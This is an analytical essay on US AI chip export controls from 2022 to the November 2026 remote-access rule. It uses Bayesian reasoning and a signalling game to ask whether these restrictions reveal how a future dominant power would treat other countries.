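# What Present AI Export Controls Reveal About a Future Dominant Power's Conduct

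## The restrictions since 2022 and the promise to share later

Export controls are government rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country, and for whom. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips from China, and it has widened, loosened and rewritten them several times. Meanwhile, some prominent advocates of an American lead in AI have argued that everyone would gain if the United States and its allies got ahead first and then offered the rest of the world a share. Other governments can already see countries being denied AI chips, rented computing power or advanced models, while the sharing lies in the future. People disagree about whether this exclusion is evidence of how a dominant United States would behave.

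An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of calculations at once. Developers need these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using vast amounts of data until it performs well, and then to run it for users. Only a few companies can make the chips, which need a scarce, specialised kind of memory, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A country with few of these chips can still build AI systems, but generally more slowly and at greater cost.

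A developer can also use chips without owning them, by renting time in someone else's data centre, which can be in any country. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign capacity supplies about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%. If that is roughly right, nearly half of China's AI computing power has come through routes that the controls failed to close. Much of the later rule-making is an attempt to close them.

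### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, released the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. The rules required a licence to ship certain advanced chips to China and also restricted chipmaking technology. They were the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

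Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could still sell China chips that it had designed to fall just below the performance limits. In October 2023 BIS restricted those too, under rules that took effect on 17 November. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the package kept the licence requirement for China and aimed to limit Beijing's ability to buy and make high-end chips of military importance. BIS also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to chips exported anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether a Chinese firm that only rented time on chips in Malaysia counted as such an entity. Chinese firms concluded that they could rent chips they could not buy, and Southeast Asian countries rose quickly up the list of chip importers. National Law Review's *BIS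 Buys a New Toaster* attributes that rise to BIS's omission.

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a further series of rules on chips, chipmaking equipment and AI, which BIS issued in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency and the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term. The most ambitious, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in tiers, and new controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) of some AI models. The licensing system would have applied to friendly governments as well as hostile ones. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. No replacement followed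 for eighteen months, during which data centres that could serve Chinese customers multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration halted direct sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the American limits. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

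The H200 is a more powerful chip, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. In December 2025, two months after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China and that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which officials consider licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X, and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. Until then, officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse such licences.

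The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce had approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

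Few of these chips seem to have reached China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. A Commerce official told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China and has told investors to expect no revenue from there. The records are therefore a good measure of what Washington was prepared to allow, but not of what China received.

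### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November 2026, filed it for public inspection the next day and brought it into force on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect while BIS was still collecting comments. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but it covers the same hardware.

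The rule mainly targets rented computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The requirement also applies to operators that already hold the chips and later take on such customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips these companies can access at one data centre or several linked ones. That is the capacity of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced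 AI Chips* (2026) describes this as notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have treated more than twice as much as a low-volume order that needed no licence.

Officials will review applications case by case. Data centres that supplied such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS is concerned that companies could use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It exempts computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users, because it considers this use a smaller threat to national security.

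The legal basis is less certain than the text suggests. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that bought them or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

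The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that needs a licence, with an exception for preapproved entities. BIS warns that governments which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system. In the same document, BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and notes that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

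The rule affected third countries within days. Damac, a Dubai-based data-centre operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up a deposit on a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule came into force, and operators across the region who had built for Chinese clients began looking harder for American ones. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

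Congress may go further. By 4 December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, for at least 18 months according to Eastland and permanently according to Lau and colleagues. It would also make it harder for future administrations to loosen the restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear trend towards tighter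 control since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair summary, although the H20 and H200 decisions don't fit a simple story of continuity.

### Lead first, share afterwards

The Commerce Department has attached no promise of later sharing to its November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", which is an offer to sell. The promise to share comes from private advocates, and its best-known versions are in two 2024 essays. Both propose the lead-then-share plan: win a lead in AI first, then offer others its benefits or a say.

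In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "entente strategy" for powerful AI, by which he means AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive work. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and using export controls to block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

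With that advantage the coalition would build military superiority, which Amodei calls "the stick". "The carrot" is a share in the benefits of powerful AI for a growing circle of countries that support the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. The rest of his essay suggests that the main benefits might include cures for disease and faster growth in poor countries. Adversaries would become more and more isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain, which for them means giving up the competition. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to use it for weapons. He also hopes that the democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which he calls an "eternal 1991".

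Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes more bluntly about power in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects that whoever first has AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive economic and military advantage. The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which means the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. A state with this advantage would be a hegemon, so much stronger than all others that none could check it.

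Aschenbrenner would offer different terms to different countries. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help develop the technology. A broader group of countries, some of them not democracies, would receive its peaceful benefits and a commitment that the United States would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would agree not to build their own and accept safety rules and limits on military uses. China and other adversaries would get an offer last, once it was clear that the United States would win. They would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in their internal affairs in exchange for joining a nonproliferation regime. Amodei would offer everyone the same bargain and wait for rivals to accept it, while Aschenbrenner would approach rivals only when they had little left to bargain with. Neither scheme gives rivals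 a part in deciding how the leader uses its AI.

Governments outside the leading coalition have to respond before they know whether the leader will keep its word. China has to decide how much to spend on its own chips and models, and Malaysia and Brazil have to decide how far to build their data centres around American suppliers and conditions. These choices take years to reverse, and they depend on whether a government believes the offer now. The present restrictions are among the few actions it can examine to judge that offer.

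On the realist view, any government in Washington's position would deny its chief rival the best chips, so the restrictions reveal little about the government that imposed them. By the time a state becomes dominant, its leaders and incentives will have changed, so its earlier export rules will be a poor guide to what it does.

On the institutional view, agencies, laws and habits outlast the leaders who create them, and each restriction becomes the starting point for the next. A state that has spent years building the means to exclude others is therefore more likely to keep doing so when nobody can stop it.

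## When a present act is evidence about later conduct

Export controls might be evidence about several things a hegemon could do. It could coerce other countries by threatening or attacking them. It could keep the most capable AI to itself, refusing to sell or rent out the models and the chips that run them. Or it could keep AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, to itself.

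A government might do one of these without the others. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, many countries would give up building their own advanced AI and still receive its peaceful benefits. A hegemon could also share medicines with countries that obeyed it and threaten those that did not, which is one way Amodei's carrot and stick could turn out. A hegemon with little interest in other countries might neither threaten them nor share anything with them.

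In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is coercion in its most extreme form, and they call it "trampling". The United States could meet their standard without sharing any of AI's benefits, which they consider separately. If American AI helped to eradicate diseases, rivals would gain too, and this might offset some of their fear of coercion.

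Of a future dominant power's possible acts, present export controls most closely resemble keeping the most capable AI from others. The November rule limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent but does not cover medicines or money. A government might refuse to sell China chips because it fears their use in weapons, and still gladly sell it a cancer drug. Anyone who cites export controls as evidence of how a dominant power would behave therefore has to say which behaviour they mean.

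### The likelihood ratio

Suppose, to simplify, that a government is either generous or domineering. A generous government would share and not coerce, while a domineering one would do the opposite. Observers cannot see which type a government is, so they have to infer it from what the government does.

An act is evidence about whether a government is domineering or generous only if one type is more likely to do it than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for how much to update. The new odds that the government is domineering equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the act if the government is domineering divided by its probability if the government is generous. If the odds were even and the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. If both types are equally likely to do the act,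 the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

A domineering government would almost certainly restrict its rival's access to chips, but a generous one might be nearly as likely to do so. The restrictions may therefore be weak evidence about which kind of government Washington is. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, uses "diagnosticity" for how well evidence helps distinguish between theories. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares undiagnostic evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Analysts often find that most of the evidence for their favourite theory is undiagnostic. Heuer advises them to take one item at a time and ask how probable it would be under each theory.

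The ratio does not depend on what the observer believed beforehand, so two people can agree on how likely each type is to restrict and still reach different conclusions because they started from different odds. Someone who is already 90% sure that Washington is domineering can become only slightly more sure when it does something a domineering government would do.

### From the present government to a later one

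A forecast about a hegemon concerns a later government, perhaps several elections away, so the present government's type also has to persist, at least partly. The carry-over factor measures how much more likely a later government is to be domineering if the present one is domineering than if it is generous.

Let *b* be the observer's probability that the present government is domineering. Let *d* be the chance that the later government is domineering if the present one is, and *g* the chance if the present one is generous. The forecast is the average of the two chances, weighted by the observer's belief:

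forecast = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *g* = *g* + (*d* − *g*) × *b*

The carry-over factor is *d* − *g*. When the observer sees the government restrict, *b* changes. If *d* and *g* stay the same, then:

**change in forecast = carry-over factor × change in belief about the present government**

Suppose a domineering government has a 90% chance of a domineering successor and a generous one has a 10% chance. The carry-over factor is the difference between these, 0.8. If the estimated probability that the present government is domineering rises by 10 percentage points, the forecast probability of a domineering successor rises by 8.

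A forecast can be gloomy even if the carry-over factor is zero. Patell and Guest mention the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Someone who thinks dominance would corrupt any government, whatever it was like before, would set both *d* and *g* at, say, 90%. They should expect a domineering hegemon, but they should not treat today's export controls as evidence of how it will behave. The factor can even be negative if voters tend to react against a domineering government by electing its opposite. A restriction today would then be evidence that the later government will be generous.

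When power changes hands more than once, the carry-over factors multiply, as long as each new government's type depends only on the type of the one before it. Two changes with a factor of 0.8 each give 0.64, and five give about a third. In Patell and Guest's simple model of the same problem, a restrained government turns aggressive with probability *p* before it becomes dominant, and an aggressive one stays aggressive, so the carry-over factor is 1 − *p*.

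The formula assumes that the act bears on the future only through the present government's type, so *d* and *g* stay the same whether or not the government restricts. Under this assumption, an observer cannot learn more from the act about the later type than about the present one. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys and extends. The paper also describes Dobrushin's coefficient, which measures how much of a difference survives a noisy step. With only two types, the coefficient equals the size of the carry-over factor.

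Realists dispute both parts of the formula. If any government in Washington's position would restrict exports, a restriction does not change beliefs about the present government. If leaders and aims change completely before dominance, the carry-over factor is zero. Because the two parts are multiplied, either claim, if true, would mean that the restriction is no evidence about later conduct. Defenders of the institutional view usually stress continuity, which raises the carry-over factor. But even with perfect continuity, a restriction would not be evidence if both types of government were equally likely to impose it.

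### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer initially thinks the present government is equally likely to be domineering or generous, and that a domineering government would restrict exports with probability 0.95. The observer's conclusion after seeing a restriction then depends on how often a generous government would also restrict exports.

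In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, 100 are domineering and 100 are generous, so an observer starts with a 50% belief that any one of them is domineering. Domineering governments restrict with probability 0.95. If generous governments restrict with probability 0.75, then 95 of the 170 governments that restrict are domineering, or 55.9%, and seeing a restriction raises the observer's belief by 5.9 points. If generous governments restrict with probability only 0.30, then 95 of the 125 that restrict are domineering, or 76%, and the belief rises by 26 points.

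Suppose two changes of government come between the restriction and dominance, each with a carry-over factor of 0.8. The combined factor of 0.64 reduces the change in the forecast to 3.8 points if generous governments usually restrict, and to 16.6 points if they seldom do.

| | Generous governments restrict with probability 0.75 | Generous governments restrict with probability 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
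| Likelihood ratio of a restriction | 1.27 | 3.17 |
| Belief that the present government is domineering, after a restriction | 55.9% (up 5.9 points) | 76% (up 26 points) |
| Change in the forecast after a restriction | up 3.8 points | up 16.6 points |
| Belief that the present government is domineering, after openness | 16.7% (down 33.3 points) | 6.7% (down 43.3 points) |
| Change in the forecast after openness | down 21.3 points | down 27.7 points |

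The table also covers governments that leave a rival's access open. If generous governments restrict with probability 0.75, only 30 of the 200 governments stay open, and five of those are domineering. Openness would therefore lower the observer's belief that a government is domineering from 50% to 16.7%, a fall of 33 points, while a restriction would raise it by only 5.9 points. When most governments of both types restrict, staying open is much stronger evidence of a government's type than restricting is.

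This follows from a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "mixing". The belief before an observation must equal the average of the possible beliefs after it, weighted by how probable each observation is. In the example, 85% of governments restrict and 15% do not, so the small rise in belief after seeing a restriction must balance a much larger fall after seeing none. Heuer similarly argues that the steps an adversary has not taken to prepare an attack may matter more than the ones it has.

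Real openness is harder to interpret than the openness in the example. Washington approved H200 sales to China, which a generous government might have done, but so might a domineering one that wanted its share of the proceeds. The approvals are evidence of generosity only if a generous government was more likely to grant them than a domineering one.

How much 3.8 points matters depends on the decision a government has to make. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival prefers to start a war early if the chance of being overpowered later, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, exceeds the loss from fighting now. If being overpowered would be 20 times as bad for the rival as the war, it would fight once it put the chance above 5%. A rise from 3% to 7% would therefore lead it to fight, while a rise from 50% to 54% would change nothing because it would already have decided to. A country choosing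 whether to build its data centres around American chips has much less to lose, and may need a much larger change before it alters its plans.

The example can also show that the same restriction is stronger evidence about some kinds of later conduct than others. We can define the two types by the conduct in question, such as whether a government would share its medicines. Many governments that would share medicines would still deny a rival advanced chips, so the probability of 0.75 seems more accurate. Fewer governments that would give a rival their most capable AI would deny it older chips today, so 0.30 seems better there. For coercion, the right number depends on why governments restrict. If they restrict mostly because they fear attack, governments that would never coerce anyone may impose restrictions almost as often as those that would.

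A long series of restrictions is not necessarily much stronger evidence than one. If five restrictions each had a likelihood ratio of 1.27 and were independent given the government's type, together they would raise belief to about 76%, the same level as the single restriction in the table's right-hand column. But restrictions are seldom independent, so this calculation usually overstates the evidence. A generous government that had set the 2022 limits would probably also have issued the 2023 rule that closed Nvidia's way around them, so the second rule adds little once an observer has seen the first.

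### Revealing the future and causing it

Someone who is out of work this year is more likely than other people to be out of work next year. One possible reason is that something about them, such as poor health, makes it hard to hold a job, in which case this year's unemployment is a sign of a problem they already had. Another possible reason is that employers distrust a gap in a CV, in which case this year's unemployment helps to cause next year's.

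Patell and Guest distinguish between acts that give adversaries information about American intentions and acts that change what the United States would later want, or be able, to do. Some acts do both. A government that mobilises its troops in a crisis shows that it is willing to make sacrifices, and it also improves its chances if war breaks out. Likewise, an export control can reveal a willingness to exclude, leave later governments with offices, legal powers and habits that make exclusion easier, or do both.

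If restrictions have effects of this kind, the formula's assumption fails, because the chance of a domineering later government depends on whether the present one restricted as well as on its type. Suppose that a restriction makes a domineering later government 10 points likelier, whichever type is in power now. In the version of the example where generous governments restrict with probability 0.75, the observer expected a restriction with 85% probability, so the forecast already included 8.5 of those points. Seeing the restriction adds the other 1.5 points, on top of the 3.8 points from what it reveals about the present government's type, for a total of 5.3.

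Now suppose that every government, of either type, would restrict, and that the observer knows this. Seeing the restriction then changes neither the observer's belief about the government nor their forecast, which already allowed for the restriction's effects. The restriction may still have made later exclusion more likely. This gives the institutional view an answer to the claim that any leader would restrict, because a restriction can change what later governments do even if it gives no evidence about the government that imposed it.

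Lifting the export controls could make later exclusion less likely if the controls help to cause it, but if they merely reveal a domineering government, lifting them leaves it just as domineering.

A restriction can also be evidence about later exclusion without revealing the government's type or causing that exclusion. Hostility between the United States and China could lead Washington to restrict chips now and, if it lasted, lead a later government of any type to exclude China. After seeing the restriction, an observer who had underestimated this hostility would be right to expect more exclusion of China later. But the restriction would not justify concluding that Washington would treat Brazil the same way.

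## Whether a generous and a domineering government would restrict alike

Realists can argue that any government ahead of a military rival in AI would deny that rival the best chips. Doing so costs American companies money, but not enough to stop either a generous government or a domineering one. On this view, both types would restrict, so an observer learns nothing from a restriction about which type is in power.

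In signalling theory, which studies how actions reveal what observers cannot see directly, an act pools two types of actor if both would do it and separates them if only one would. Complete pooling corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. Most real acts fall in between, because some governments of each type would do them and some would not. The realist conclusion follows if the claims about cost and about what any government would do are both true. The claim about cost is easier to defend.

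### Why a costly restriction can still be uninformative

Calling the controls "cheap" suggests that they cost little, but in signalling theory the size of a cost matters less than whether it is higher for one type than for the other. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see how able applicants are, but they can learn something from a degree because less able people find it harder to earn. If everyone found a degree equally hard to earn and equally worth having, employers would learn nothing from it, however many years it took. What game theorists call "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make, is the simplest case of a cost that is the same for everyone.

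A control can therefore cost billions and still be cheap in the sense used here. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues revised in 2025, estimates the costs to American suppliers of Chinese firms that Washington had placed under export controls. On Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, they report that in the twenty days after news of the controls, the suppliers' shares returned 2.5% less than a standard market model predicted. This amounted to $130 billion of lost market value, or $857 million for the average supplier, according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The suppliers also lost profits, jobs and bank lending, and struggled to find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The study covers controls on selected Chinese firms, so the AI chip rules account for only part of these losses.

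Nvidia's accounts show some of the financial effects of the AI chip rules. When the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it told investors to expect about $8 billion in lost sales in the next. Nvidia still grew despite these large losses. In the quarter ending in October 2026 it had revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), and it forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

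Companies and their shareholders bear most of these costs, and a domineering government has no obvious reason to mind them less than a generous one. This supports the realist claim, although the costs sometimes change policy. Protests from industry and allies preceded the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, and H20 sales resumed three months after the administration stopped them. Companies can evidently make a government restrict less than it had planned. But the costs would distinguish the two types of government only if they deterred generous governments more often than domineering ones, and the figures give no evidence that they do.

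A generous government, by definition, wants other countries to gain from AI, so it gives some weight to a Malaysian company's losses from export controls. A domineering government cares about those losses only when Malaysia can retaliate. The two should therefore differ most over restrictions that harm other countries a lot and improve American security only a little.

### The proof that sunk costs cannot separate the types

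Patell and Guest consider whether a state on its way to dominance could reassure its rival by incurring a large "sunk" cost now, meaning one it bears whatever it does later. They show that this would not work, using a game adapted from the political scientist James Fearon's work on how states demonstrate their willingness to fight.

The game has two players, a rising state and its rival. The state is either restrained or aggressive. These types roughly match generous and domineering, but they concern only coercion. The state knows its own type, but the rival knows only the probability of each. The state first gives up an amount *m*, which may be zero. The rival sees this amount and decides whether to start a preventive war to stop the state from becoming dominant. If the rival does not attack, the state becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position.

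War costs each side *c*. Exploiting dominance is worth *V* to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival *L*, which is more than *c*. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Restrained state | Aggressive state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −*c* − *m* | −*c* − *m* | −*c* |
| No attack, and the state exploits its dominance | −*m* | *V* − *m* | −*L* |
| No attack, and the state holds back | −*m* | −*m* | 0 |

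Suppose the payment separated the types, so that restrained states paid, aggressive states did not, and the rival attacked only those that had not paid. An aggressive state would then be attacked and get −*c*. If it paid, the rival would take it for a restrained state and leave it alone, and it would get *V* − *m*. It would therefore rather pay if *m* is less than *V* + *c*. A restrained state gains nothing from dominance and pays only to avoid the war, so it would never pay more than *c*. An aggressive state would thus match any payment a restrained state was willing to make, so the payment could not separate them.

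If war would mean a loss of 10 and exploiting dominance a gain of 50, a restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid an attack, and an aggressive one would accept up to 60. Both would accept a cost of 8, so the rival learns nothing from it. Only an aggressive state would accept a cost of 30, which ought to worry the rival. The same comparison holds if the sunk cost only makes an attack less likely, since an aggressive state always has more to gain from being left alone. So in this game a sunk cost cannot be even weak evidence of restraint.

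Patell and Guest then add a further loss, *r*, which an aggressive state suffers if it becomes dominant and holds back, because it fears that the rival will catch up. Sunk costs still do not separate the types. A penalty for exploiting dominance can, but only if it is very large. Suppose the penalty is 70 and *r* is 15. A restrained state can accept the penalty because it will never incur it. An aggressive state that accepted it would end up with −20 if it exploited its dominance and −15 if it held back, so it would prefer to fight now at a cost of 10.

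### Would a domineering state hide its intentions?

Patell and Guest's model covers attempts to reassure a rival, which export controls do not do, so applying their result to exclusion is a further step. The nearest equivalent to their costly gesture would be to leave exports open and accept a smaller lead. If that worked like a sunk cost, a domineering government would be at least as willing to do it as a generous one, because it would gain more from looking harmless until it was strong. It would be the government least likely to openly cut off its rival, so controls would, if anything, be evidence that a government was not domineering.

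But openness also strengthens the rival and makes dominance less likely, so it is not a sunk cost. Losing a chance of dominance hurts a domineering government more than a generous one, which would not have exploited it. To see which effect is larger, suppose that both types value security equally and that the domineering type also values the chance to exploit dominance. The domineering type will then have a stronger preference than the generous type for whichever policy makes its dominance more likely.

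Suppose a state would have a 60% chance of dominance with controls and a 40% chance with open exports, as long as its rival did not attack first. If controls created a 5% risk of such an attack, the chance of dominance with controls would fall to 57%. A domineering government would still lose 17 percentage points by opening up, so it would be more inclined to restrict than a generous one. It would prefer to look generous only if the risk of attack under controls exceeded one in three, since its chance of dominance with controls would then fall below 40%.

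The risk of an attack over chips seems far below that level. Patell and Guest point out that analysts disagree widely about preventive war over AI. So far, though, China has responded mainly by spending billions on its own chip and AI industries. Hiding also requires patience, because a president who expects to leave office before dominance arrives gains little by giving up part of the lead to make a successor look trustworthy.

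A domineering government that hides its aims until it is dominant would more plausibly act generously where doing so barely weakens its position. It could give speeches about sharing, donate medicines or sell chips to friendly countries without losing its lead over its main rival, so such acts are poor evidence of generosity. Letting its main rival buy the best chips would be better evidence, because that would reduce the lead. This supports the earlier worked example, in which openness towards the rival was much stronger evidence than a restriction. A restriction is still weak evidence of a domineering government, because a generous one might also restrict chips if it feared its rival's weapons enough.

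### What else Washington could have done

Any government might limit a military rival's access to the very best chips, but not necessarily as much, as broadly or for as long as Washington has. If governments in similar positions have chosen less severe policies, the severity of Washington's controls may be evidence of whether it is generous or domineering, even if its decision to restrict is not.

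In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, and had let its limits move as the technology advanced. For chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Earlier American governments were also ahead of China and regarded it as a military competitor, but they restricted its access to chips less severely. They might still have done what Biden did if they had seen how important AI would become.

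Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, describes the choices still open two years later. He interviewed companies, academics and policymakers across the American political spectrum, and officials and analysts in cities including Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. He found three strategies. Supporters of "control" would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of allies, supporters of "diffusion" would sell American technology abroad as fast as possible, and supporters of "leverage" would trade access for concessions.

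A generous government could share some of the fears behind export controls. A host government could steal the model weights in an American-built data centre on its territory, or seize the data centre. If more countries could build the most advanced AI, each would be under more pressure to cut corners on safety. Advocates of diffusion reply that controls may strengthen foreign competitors. American limits on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and Saudi Arabia, which has had trouble buying American chips, has invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

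These disagreements are mostly about countries other than China. Some advocates of diffusion accept limited hardware controls, though almost all oppose software controls. So there was wide support in Washington for keeping some hardware from China, but no such agreement about the Gulf states or India. This suggests the realist claim is roughly right about limiting the main rival's access to the best chips, but much weaker about other countries.

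Export promotion was also an option. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends that the United States help finance computing infrastructure in important foreign markets, train people there to use AI, and sign trade agreements that encourage reliance on American suppliers. It proposes these measures alongside controls on China.

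Promotion is not necessarily more generous than restriction, however. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an adviser to Trump, has called for spreading American open-source models "to drive American and Western AI to absolute global dominance", according to Winter-Levy. A domineering government might prefer that foreigners depend on its technology, since it could later threaten to withdraw it. Either selling to a country or excluding it could therefore serve a government that wanted power over that country.

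The administration tried conditional sales to China itself with the H200. According to the law firm Covington (2026), in addition to the 25% fee, an independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips, and chips that reach China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. The same administration had earlier stopped sales of the weaker H20, so policy towards the main rival can change substantially without a change of government.

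Washington could also have limited only a few uses, such as weapons design and surveillance, and left the rest of the market open. Instead, the November rule covers rented computing power in general and exempts only commercial recommender systems. The exemption shows that BIS is willing to distinguish between uses, at least when it considers one of them a small threat. But the same chip can rank videos and train a cyber-weapon, and an exporter has little means of checking how it is used. A generous government that was seriously worried about weapons might therefore also restrict the chips rather than the uses.

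Almost any government in Washington's place would probably have restricted China's access to some extent, but Washington chose the scope and terms. Milder policies were available, though that does not prove a generous government would have chosen them.

### Which details could tell the types apart

The details of a restriction can be stronger evidence about a government than the decision to restrict. In the earlier example, where generous governments usually restrict too, seeing a restriction raised the observer's belief that a government was domineering only to 55.9%. Suppose 60% of the domineering governments that restrict also cut off countries that pose little threat, but only 20% of the generous ones do. With these invented numbers, an observer who saw both acts would be 79% sure the government was domineering. If the government restricted only its rival, the observer's belief would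 fall to 39%, which is lower than before the government did anything, so a narrow restriction would be evidence of generosity.

A generous government and a domineering one could differ in the aims their officials state, how broadly they restrict exports, the conditions they set for lifting the restrictions, and how they treat countries that are not rivals.

BIS described the chips that the 2023 rules aimed to keep from China as "critical for military advantage". Sullivan's demand for the largest possible lead was broader. He later summed up the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military importance. His two statements are compatible, since a government can seek the largest possible lead in a few technologies. But hospitals as well as armies run software on advanced chips, so controlling those chips affects much of the civilian economy. The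 law firm Squire Patton Boggs read the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its domestic chip industry, both of which BIS regarded as substantial security risks.

Members of Congress have been blunter. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". He is not part of the executive branch, however, and he was addressing voters as well as Beijing.

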